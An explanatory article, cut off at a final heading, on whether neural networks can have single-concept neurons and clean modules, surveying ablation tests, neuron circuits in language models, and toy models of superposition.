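# Can neural networks be built with localised meaning and clean module boundaries?

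## What would localised meaning and clean module boundaries be in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. In human-written software, a variable usually stands for one thing, and the program is divided into parts with defined jobs. Trained networks mostly lack both properties.

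In a neural network with localised meaning, a particular place in the network, ideally a single unit, would stand for one concept, as a well-named variable does in a program. A clean module boundary would surround a group of units that an engineer could study, change or remove without disturbing the rest of the network, like a part of a program with a defined job. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks learn and why they behave as they do, have tried both to build networks with these properties and to find the properties hidden in networks that seem to lack them.

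### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

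Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the desired one, a quantity called the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent, and training a large model takes a great many such steps. The loss ordinarily depends only on the output, so nothing directly rewards a neuron for having a meaning that a person could state. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly says that engineers design the rules for training the company's models, and the models' specific behaviours emerge from that training.

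Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a wider layer of neurons, applies the fixed function to each one, and compresses the result back to the original width. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as

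h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_mid)

where h_old is the stream as it enters the layer and h_mid is the stream once attention has added its output. Because every part adds to the stream, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts wrote along the way. That makes it possible to ask what each part contributed.

Individual neurons in the MLP are a natural place to look for concepts, because the fixed function acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the individual numbers, so an engineer could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation. A concept there may well lie along a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one neuron or in a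 pattern across many. They use the term "neuron basis" when they describe a layer neuron by neuron.

### The comparison with a program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's memory, and neurons or directions to variables. Like someone reverse-engineering a binary, an interpretability researcher has no variable names and sometimes has to work out where one variable stops and the next begins. A weight of 0.7 between two neurons is meaningless until one knows what the neurons represent, just as the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y are.

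Olah ranks meaningful variables above modules because a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory did not divide into coherent variables would be far harder. On this view, understanding a program requires meaningful variables, and modules make it easier.

A boundary between modules is cleaner the less each module depends on the internal details of the others. In the classic account of modules, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), Parnas wanted programmers to be able to change one module drastically without touching the others, and to study a system one module at a time. The paper's example is a small indexing program that stores lines of text, rotates the words of each line, and sorts the results. If the modules follow the steps of the flowchart, they all depend on how the lines are stored in memory, so packing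 the characters differently means changing every module. The alternative is to confine the storage details to one module and have the others get characters through fixed calls, so that only one module has to change.

Parnas noticed, however, that the two versions of the indexing program could be identical once compiled. The boundaries exist in the source code, for the people who read and change it, and may disappear from the code that runs. A trained network has no source code to go back to, so asking for clean boundaries in its weights means asking for something that compiled software does not always have.

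Plenty of working software lacks clear boundaries even in its source code. Foote and Yoder (1997), in *Big Ball of Mud*, described programs with misleading variable names, functions that perform several unrelated tasks, and important data open to every part of the system. They considered this the most common software architecture in practice. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, mapped the dependencies between files in 1,286 releases of 17 applications. In each release, they looked for the largest group in which every file depended, directly or indirectly, on every other. This group held 16% of a release's files on average and 75% at most. It held 12.5% in the last sampled release of the MySQL database and 45.7% in that of OpenOffice's word processor. The files in these groups were often scattered across the program's official modules. The sample was not random, and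 dependencies between files do not show that the code's meaning is muddled. But most of these programs were large and had many users, which suggests that pressure to be useful does not by itself produce clean boundaries, and we should probably not expect it to in neural networks.

### Local and distributed representation

The question of whether one unit should stand for one thing is older than modern networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the two extremes their current names. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

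In neuroscience, the equivalent of a fully local representation is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the idea began as a joke. The paper also notes that the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which researchers found in a human brain, responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, as well.

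Hinton and colleagues preferred distributed patterns partly because they generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, the obvious update changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections. With distributed patterns, chimpanzees and gorillas share many active units, so the new fact carries over to gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the link from the units that apes share and leave the link from the units specific to chimpanzees. A network with one unit per animal would need an additional mechanism to generalise this way.

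They also doubted that local networks were as easy to understand as they looked. Someone who has set every connection by hand may feel that they understand the network's behaviour, but this can be an illusion if the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

However, distributed patterns and modules can coexist. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each, so that representations are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Readable neurons can also coexist with distributed representation. Olah's example is a word vector with separate directions for singular or plural, male or female, and large or small. One could rotate the vector so that each property fell on its own neuron, and the word would still be a pattern across several neurons. Similarly,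 a chimpanzee and a gorilla could share a neuron that means "ape". Each animal would still have a distributed representation, made up of neurons that each represent one property, and what the network learned about one animal and onions would still generalise to the other.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

People who call a network readable or modular may mean any of four properties, and a network can have some without the others.

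The most familiar form of localised meaning is one meaning per unit. A neuron with this property is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. For Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" should be strongly active on the word and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should also push the model's output towards or away from blue things. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Olah found it hard to say why a "car detector" seems to be a single thing and a "car and cat detector" an arbitrary mixture. One definition Olah floated is that a feature is anything that would ideally have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons, which allows for features no human has a word for.

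A meaning should also hold on all inputs. Researchers often study a network on one narrow task, but a neuron that seems to track carried digits in addition problems might do something different in French prose. Earlier work found that components can have different functions on different subsets of the inputs, so *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests the meaning of individual weights over the full range of training text.

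Parts of a network are separable if an engineer can remove or change one and leave the others working. A part can have a clear meaning without being separable. For example, a neuron might represent "plural noun" on every input, but the network might use it for verb agreement, translation and counting. Deleting the neuron to damage translation would then also damage the other two.

The last property is coverage, which means that the description accounts for the whole computation. Much work in the field describes circuits, which are sets of units and connections that each carry out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis in which a particular MLP is found to retrieve facts about Paris. The analysis may be correct about that MLP but miss other routes by which the network arrives at the same facts. Coverage may be the most important property for someone checking a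 model for hidden dangerous behaviour, because the behaviour could be in whatever the description leaves out.

### Modules and how to test for them

*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "module" in this literature. A structural module is defined by the network's weights, as a group of units with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network. A functional module is defined by what its units do, and researchers usually test for one by checking whether removing the units damages one function and spares others.

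It would be convenient if structural modules reliably became functional ones. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this in a toy network with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit, and the task required the two to exchange roughly one bit of information. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. A standard measure of structural modularity for this layout is

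Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules have no connections to each other. Even with Q above 0.4, which means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections existed, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum.

Testing for functional modules therefore requires intervention, usually ablation, which means switching off or freezing part of a network to see what it was needed for. The usual pattern to look for is a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms one function but not another, and removing part B does the reverse. This idea comes from the study of brain injuries.

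In an invented example, a small network classifies restaurant reviews as favourable or unfavourable and as English or Spanish. Guessing would get each classification right half the time. An engineer switches off five of the network's ten hidden neurons, then restores them and switches off the other five.

| | Favourable or not | English or Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons on | 95% correct | 98% correct |
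| Neurons 1–5 off | 54% correct | 96% correct |
| Neurons 6–10 off | 93% correct | 51% correct |

This is a double dissociation. The middle row alone would be weaker evidence, because judging opinions might be the harder task and so the first to get worse after any damage, but the last row rules that out.

Suppose a different network computes an opinion score *a* and a language score *b*, but stores them as a + b in neuron 1 and a − b in neuron 2. The next layer recovers *a* as half the sum of the two neurons and *b* as half their difference. If the engineer switches off neuron 1, the next layer computes (a − b)/2 for the opinion and (b − a)/2 for the language, so each score is mixed with the other. If the engineer instead removes the direction in which both neurons rise equally, this deletes *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. The two functions are therefore fully separable, even though each neuron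 carries both scores.

Real networks can have this kind of hidden separation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on several cognitive tasks and scored how cleanly ablation separated two of the tasks. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they removed sets of neurons and 0.47 when they removed combinations of neurons that an optimisation procedure had found. They had to specify in advance which two tasks the procedure should separate, so the result does not show that a network's modules can be found without that information.

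Double dissociation does not conclusively prove that a system has modules either. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) used damaged neural-network models to argue that it can appear in a system with no module dedicated to either function. Béna and Goodman warn that damaging one site at a time can mislead researchers about cause and effect.

### Why people want such networks, and two ways to get them

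Much of the demand comes from people who have to decide whether a model is safe to use. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that it is absent, and they may miss an intention that the model's outputs do not reveal. Being able to read the model's internals would give auditors another source of evidence. Developers would also like to correct one fact or habit without side effects, or to remove a dangerous capability and leave the rest intact. Auditing needs coverage, while editing and removal need separability. Even a correct account of a mechanism may not be enough for control, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a part that an engineer removes.

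Readable structure can be recovered after training or built in from the start. Sparse autoencoders, which recover it after training, are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned list. A sparse autoencoder normally stands beside the model and only approximates its activations, so its explanation doesn't fully match what the model computes. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count structure as built-in if the readable components are part of the computation itself, so that changing them directly changes the output. Built-in structure can remove the mismatch, but not always completely, because some designs that Gao and colleagues count as built-in have a side channel through which information can bypass the readable components.

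Designers who build structure into a network can choose the concepts beforehand and train units to match them. The units are then labelled from the start, but this approach won't reveal concepts that were not on the list. Alternatively, designers can constrain only the network's form, for instance by forcing most of its connection weights to be zero, and let training determine what the units represent. The network can then form concepts its designers did not think of, but someone has to work out what each unit means.

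## Do single neurons in ordinary networks stand for single concepts?

Early studies of image networks found many neurons that seemed to match recognisable concepts. Studies of language models then found so many neurons that each responded to seemingly unrelated inputs that much of the field stopped using neurons as units of analysis and turned to learned features, such as those that sparse autoencoders produce. In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons and found them easier to interpret than expected. Researchers disagree partly about what networks are like and partly about how to test a neuron, since the same neuron can seem to stand for one concept on one test and several on another.

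### How researchers test a neuron's meaning

The quickest test is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. If the top twenty sentences are all about sailing, the neuron may still respond to other subjects that the inputs didn't include. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the top sentences for neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, using several datasets. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron could have a different theme in another dataset. The same happened with combinations of neurons.

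Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single neurons match concepts in images, rather than relying on impressions. They used about 63,000 images labelled to show where objects, parts and materials appeared. For each neuron, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled regions for more than 1,000 concepts. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions covered, and a neuron that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector of that concept. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps. The researchers also rotated a layer's coordinates, which preserves all the information but turns each neuron into a mixture of neurons. Far fewer of the mixtures matched a concept, so the original neurons were special in some way.

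A neuron can match a concept without mattering much to the network, so researchers also use ablation, which means switching neurons off and measuring the effect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron in an image classifier preferred one class over the rest, then ablated neurons. Highly selective neurons were no more important to overall accuracy than neurons with no clear preference. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this but also found that losing a single neuron could badly hurt accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helped predict this damage.

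Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 was given passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate run, it was given only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The score measured how well the predictions tracked the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, put the interpretable share at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron responds to a mixture of concepts, because GPT-4 may have written a poor description or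 made poor predictions from a good one.

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for neurons that carry it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from the activations of only *k* neurons. If a classifier with *k* = 1 does well, a single neuron carries the information, but it doesn't necessarily stand for the concept. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. Across 1,500 phrases, the selected neurons scored 0.988 on average at telling text with the phrase from text without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the text that activated such a neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. Presumably these neurons were somewhat more active on the phrase than on ordinary text,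 and much more active on something else.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for one task, and whether it would need fewer sparse-autoencoder features. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers paired each sentence with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

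To test a circuit, they froze every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. If *m* is the strength of that preference, the score is

score = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full is the preference of the intact model and m_none is what remains when all the units are frozen. Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fully frozen model by 0, and the circuit alone by 3.8. The score is then 0.95. The paper calls this measure faithfulness, although it shows only that the circuit reproduces the output. In a companion test, the researchers froze the circuit and left everything else running, and there the ideal score is 0.

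There are too many possible groups of neurons to test them all, so the researchers ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect. The estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two paired sentences by how strongly the model's preference responds to that activation. This sensitivity varies between one sentence and the other, so an established method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between them. A newer method, RelP, freezes the non-linear parts of the network at the values they take on the given sentence, so that the rest behaves linearly. RelP needed one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and usually found better circuits. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model, without RelP's simplification.

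Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the MLP's outputs, which are its activations compressed back to the width of the residual stream. No operation acts on these outputs individually, and the same is true of the numbers in the residual stream. Circuits made of the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Using neurons also avoids the approximation error that a sparse autoencoder introduces.

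These circuits have relatively few neurons but many connections. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to score above 80%. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also studied a question with an intermediate step, using the chat version of the same model. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Using RelP, the researchers identified 257 neurons and chose 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. They sorted these into six groups labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a chosen factor. Adjusting any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the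 group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

### Why a small circuit does not give each neuron one meaning

According to the descriptions of those 23 neurons, one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un". Both contribute to the answer, but "Dallas" and "Austin" would be poor names for them.

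A small circuit shows that a task needs few neurons, but not how many other tasks need the same ones. Suppose that every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B served ten unrelated tasks, and that every task used 200 neurons. The model could contain small circuits for about 23,000 tasks, and every neuron would be polysemantic. A test on subject-verb agreement would not reveal this if its sentences about secretaries and cars never triggered the neurons' other nine tasks.

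In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, came closer to testing how a model reuses its neurons. They started from ten million varied passages instead of a chosen task. For each passage, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on Llama 3.1 8B's next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide them into groups. They tested the groups on ten million further passages. A group passed if removing it changed the model's prediction and if keeping it preserved the prediction when nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers were off.

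One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, has a clear and narrow role: it promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the group's effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. On 8,000 random passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the six plus four that are active on a large share of all passages, gave 0.053. Of all the passages on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

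Its members are harder to characterise. The researchers tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six neurons. One neuron in layer 14 preserved most of the behaviour on its own, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. But removing any one of the six from the full group changed almost nothing, because the other five made up for it. Someone who ablated neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

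Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of the test passages, against about 3% for randomly shuffled groups. Only 3.3% of passages had a group that accounted for twelve or more layers. A language model sorted the groups by function and put 42.3% of them under common phrases and 3.7% under retrieval and computation. The true coverage could be higher, since the method examined only the last position in each passage. The clustering algorithm assigned each neuron to at most one group per run, so the study couldn't measure how many functions a typical neuron has.

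### Strong and weak activations

In most current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a fixed function and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Positive and negative activations tend to occur on different inputs, so researchers often treat them as separate units, or "poles". Whether even one pole has a single meaning depends on how weak an activation one counts.

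Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active replacement for one layer, trained to give the same output from the same input. They used a sorting test, which measures how easily a judge can tell the inputs that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the full range. A neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent clusters.

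Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons. The researchers called a feature a "neuron feature" if the direction it reads from the residual stream and the direction it writes both closely matched those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up only 5.9% of transcoder features in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest, but they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of feature activations. They were much less common in early layers. When the researchers retrained the transcoders from a different random start, neuron features tended to come back, while the other features varied more.

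In the layer where the researchers compared the two directly, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. This fits the sorting test. The transcoder seems to keep the neuron's strong activations and drop many of the weak ones. But transcoders also add some concepts that neurons lack. In the two-word-phrase experiment, the text that most activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time.

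We could ignore weak activations when interpreting a neuron if they barely affected the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the network, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

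The result looks more mixed across a wider set of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In every family of non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left an always-active expert untouched in the Qwen model. With that expert included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

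The router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly similar tokens, a neuron in that expert will seem selective whatever it responds to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

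### What counts as one concept?

Human vocabulary doesn't consistently show where one concept ends and another begins. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, so what an English speaker would call a "blue" neuron covers two concepts for a Russian speaker. Tigges and colleagues argue that triggers that look unrelated may have something in common once we understand what the network uses them for. They therefore sorted each neuron's activity into modes, according to which other parts of the network drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

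Cammarata goes further, estimating from preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. On this account, much of what looks like arbitrary mixing results from neurons' roles growing during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the finished neuron would find its triggers unrelated.

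I doubt that a shared history is enough to make them one concept, at least for practical purposes.

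## Why does ordinary training put several concepts in one neuron?

Cammarata's account of the "diy" neuron describes how a neuron can pick up new triggers during training, but not why so many neurons end up with unrelated triggers. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features have to share. But neurons can respond to several features even in a layer with enough dimensions for all of them. The features may lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, or two features may happen to start out on the same neuron and never separate.

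Most of the evidence comes from toy networks, where the experimenters choose the features and can check where each one ended up. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then restore it. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a table of weights, W, to get a shorter list of m numbers. It then uses the same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, to rebuild the original:

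h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the narrow layer, x' is the reconstruction, and b holds one adjustable constant per feature. Each column of W gives one feature's direction in the narrow layer. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted so that some features can matter more than others.

Combining the two lines gives x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The table WᵀW shows how much each feature leaks into the reconstruction of every other, an effect called interference. Two features with perpendicular directions don't interfere, but a layer of m dimensions has only m perpendicular directions.

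In one experiment, a network had 20 features and five dimensions. When every feature was always present, it stored the five most important ones along perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by using overlapping directions, at first for the less important features. Without the final ReLU, it never stored more than five, however rare the features were.

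### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the narrow layer holds a single number and there are two equally important features, each present with probability p, independently of the other.

The network could give the layer to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and use b to output the second feature's average every time. The first feature then costs nothing and the second costs its variance. Its average square is p/3 and its average is p/2, so the total cost is

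p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the network could give the two features opposite signs, with W = [1, −1], so the layer holds x₁ − x₂. A positive number stands for the first feature and a negative number for the second. If only the first is present, at 0.8, the reconstruction is (0.8, 0), which is exact. If the second is also present, at 0.3, the layer holds 0.5 and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0), which is wrong by 0.3 on each feature. In general, each error equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. The two errors occur only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The average total squared error is therefore p²/3.

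| Probability that a feature is present | Cost of ignoring one feature | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing causes less error whenever p is below 4/7, and for rare features it reduces the error by a factor of roughly 1/p. Many features of text are very rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. At that frequency, sharing would reduce the error in this example by a factor of about a million.

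Sharing a neuron is only worthwhile with the ReLU. Without it, a value of 0.8 for the first feature would also produce a reading of −0.8 for the second. The loss from sharing would then be 2p/3, which at any p is more than the loss from ignoring one feature.

The exact threshold depends on the set-up. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse a version in which each feature is either on or off and the network outputs zero for a feature it ignores. In that version, sharing is better when p is below 1/2. They also describe an odd solution in a version without b. If both features are common and important, the layer can store a blend of the two, with W close to [0.71, 0.71]. With the features used above, the blend gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, compared with p/3 for ignoring one feature. A neuron that stored such a blend would respond to both features,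 and later layers could not distinguish them.

Shi and colleagues also compare ways of reading the stored features back. In the on-or-off version, a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in each feature when features are rare, while the best linear reading recovers exactly half, however rare they are. So a researcher who looks for a feature with a linear classifier may wrongly conclude that the layer barely represents it.

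### Larger layers

High-dimensional spaces make sharing easier, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for far more than a few thousand such directions. The number of features that can be active at the same time is more tightly limited.

For example, a layer can represent three features as directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is active, its projection onto the other two directions is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is exact. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and no method of reading the layer can distinguish this from the case where none is active.

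Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this one in their trained networks, along with opposite pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra. They defined a feature's share of a dimension, which is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. They suspected that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) proves more generally that the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Once they reach that limit, one feature's share can grow only if other features' shares shrink.

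That paper also worked out when sharing makes the best use of the budget in a toy model with a simpler loss. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, it depends on a feature's kurtosis, which is its average fourth power divided by the square of its average square. Kurtosis is higher when more of the feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Features of middling importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3. Otherwise, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. For a feature that is present with probability p, uniform between −1 and 1 when present and zero otherwise, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 in the two-feature example, although the two models differ.

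Which features share a neuron also depends on which ones occur together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to appear together took perpendicular directions when there was room, while features that never appeared together tended to interfere. This may be why polysemantic neurons respond to things that seem so unrelated. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. Few images contain both, so confusing the two would rarely hurt the network's performance.

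Overlap also makes a network easier to attack. It leaves small unwanted connections between features, often called interference weights, through which an attacker can disturb an important feature by slightly changing many unimportant ones. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks when superposition formed.

### Why features need not line up with neurons

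Superposition by itself concerns directions, and the individual neurons in the first toy model's narrow layer have no special meaning. If O is any rotation, replacing W with OW rotates the whole layer but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Every rotated version has the same loss, so the loss does not favour putting a feature on one coordinate. The same is roughly true of a transformer's residual stream.

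A function such as ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, breaks this symmetry. Applied to (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the rotation, so the coordinate axes are now different from other directions. Researchers say that a layer with such a function has a privileged, or preferred, basis. The neurons in a transformer's MLP have one.

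When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the narrow layer, many neurons came to represent a single feature each. Rarer features again led to sharing, this time in the form of polysemantic neurons. That network gained little from the extra ReLU and tended to learn ways around it, so they also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a ReLU. With three features and six neurons, the network used one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but many neurons represented several when features were rare.

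When features were moderately rare, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for one or more others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found a similar pattern in Gemma 3, where neurons looked much cleaner on their strongest activations than across the full range. This supports the toy model, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

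Polysemanticity and superposition are therefore different. In the earlier example of a network that stores an opinion score and a language score as a + b and a − b, both neurons are polysemantic. But the two scores lie along perpendicular directions, so a 45-degree rotation would give each score its own neuron. Shi and colleagues count features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one accurately. When a layer holds more features than it has neurons, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

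A preferred basis doesn't guarantee alignment either. Chan gives the example of a network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and builds each square out of several ReLU neurons. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to either, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. Arguably the sum and the difference are the real features here, and the researcher was looking for the wrong ones. A commenter on Chan's post made a similar point about a neuron that tracks entropy. To someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics, it would seem to respond both to heat and to the mixing of gases.

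Chan also argues that the incentive to give each feature its own neuron is weaker when features are rare. Mixing two features on one neuron matters mainly when both are present, and rare features hardly ever occur together. Noise in training, or penalties added for other reasons, could outweigh such a small incentive.

### What data alone cannot settle

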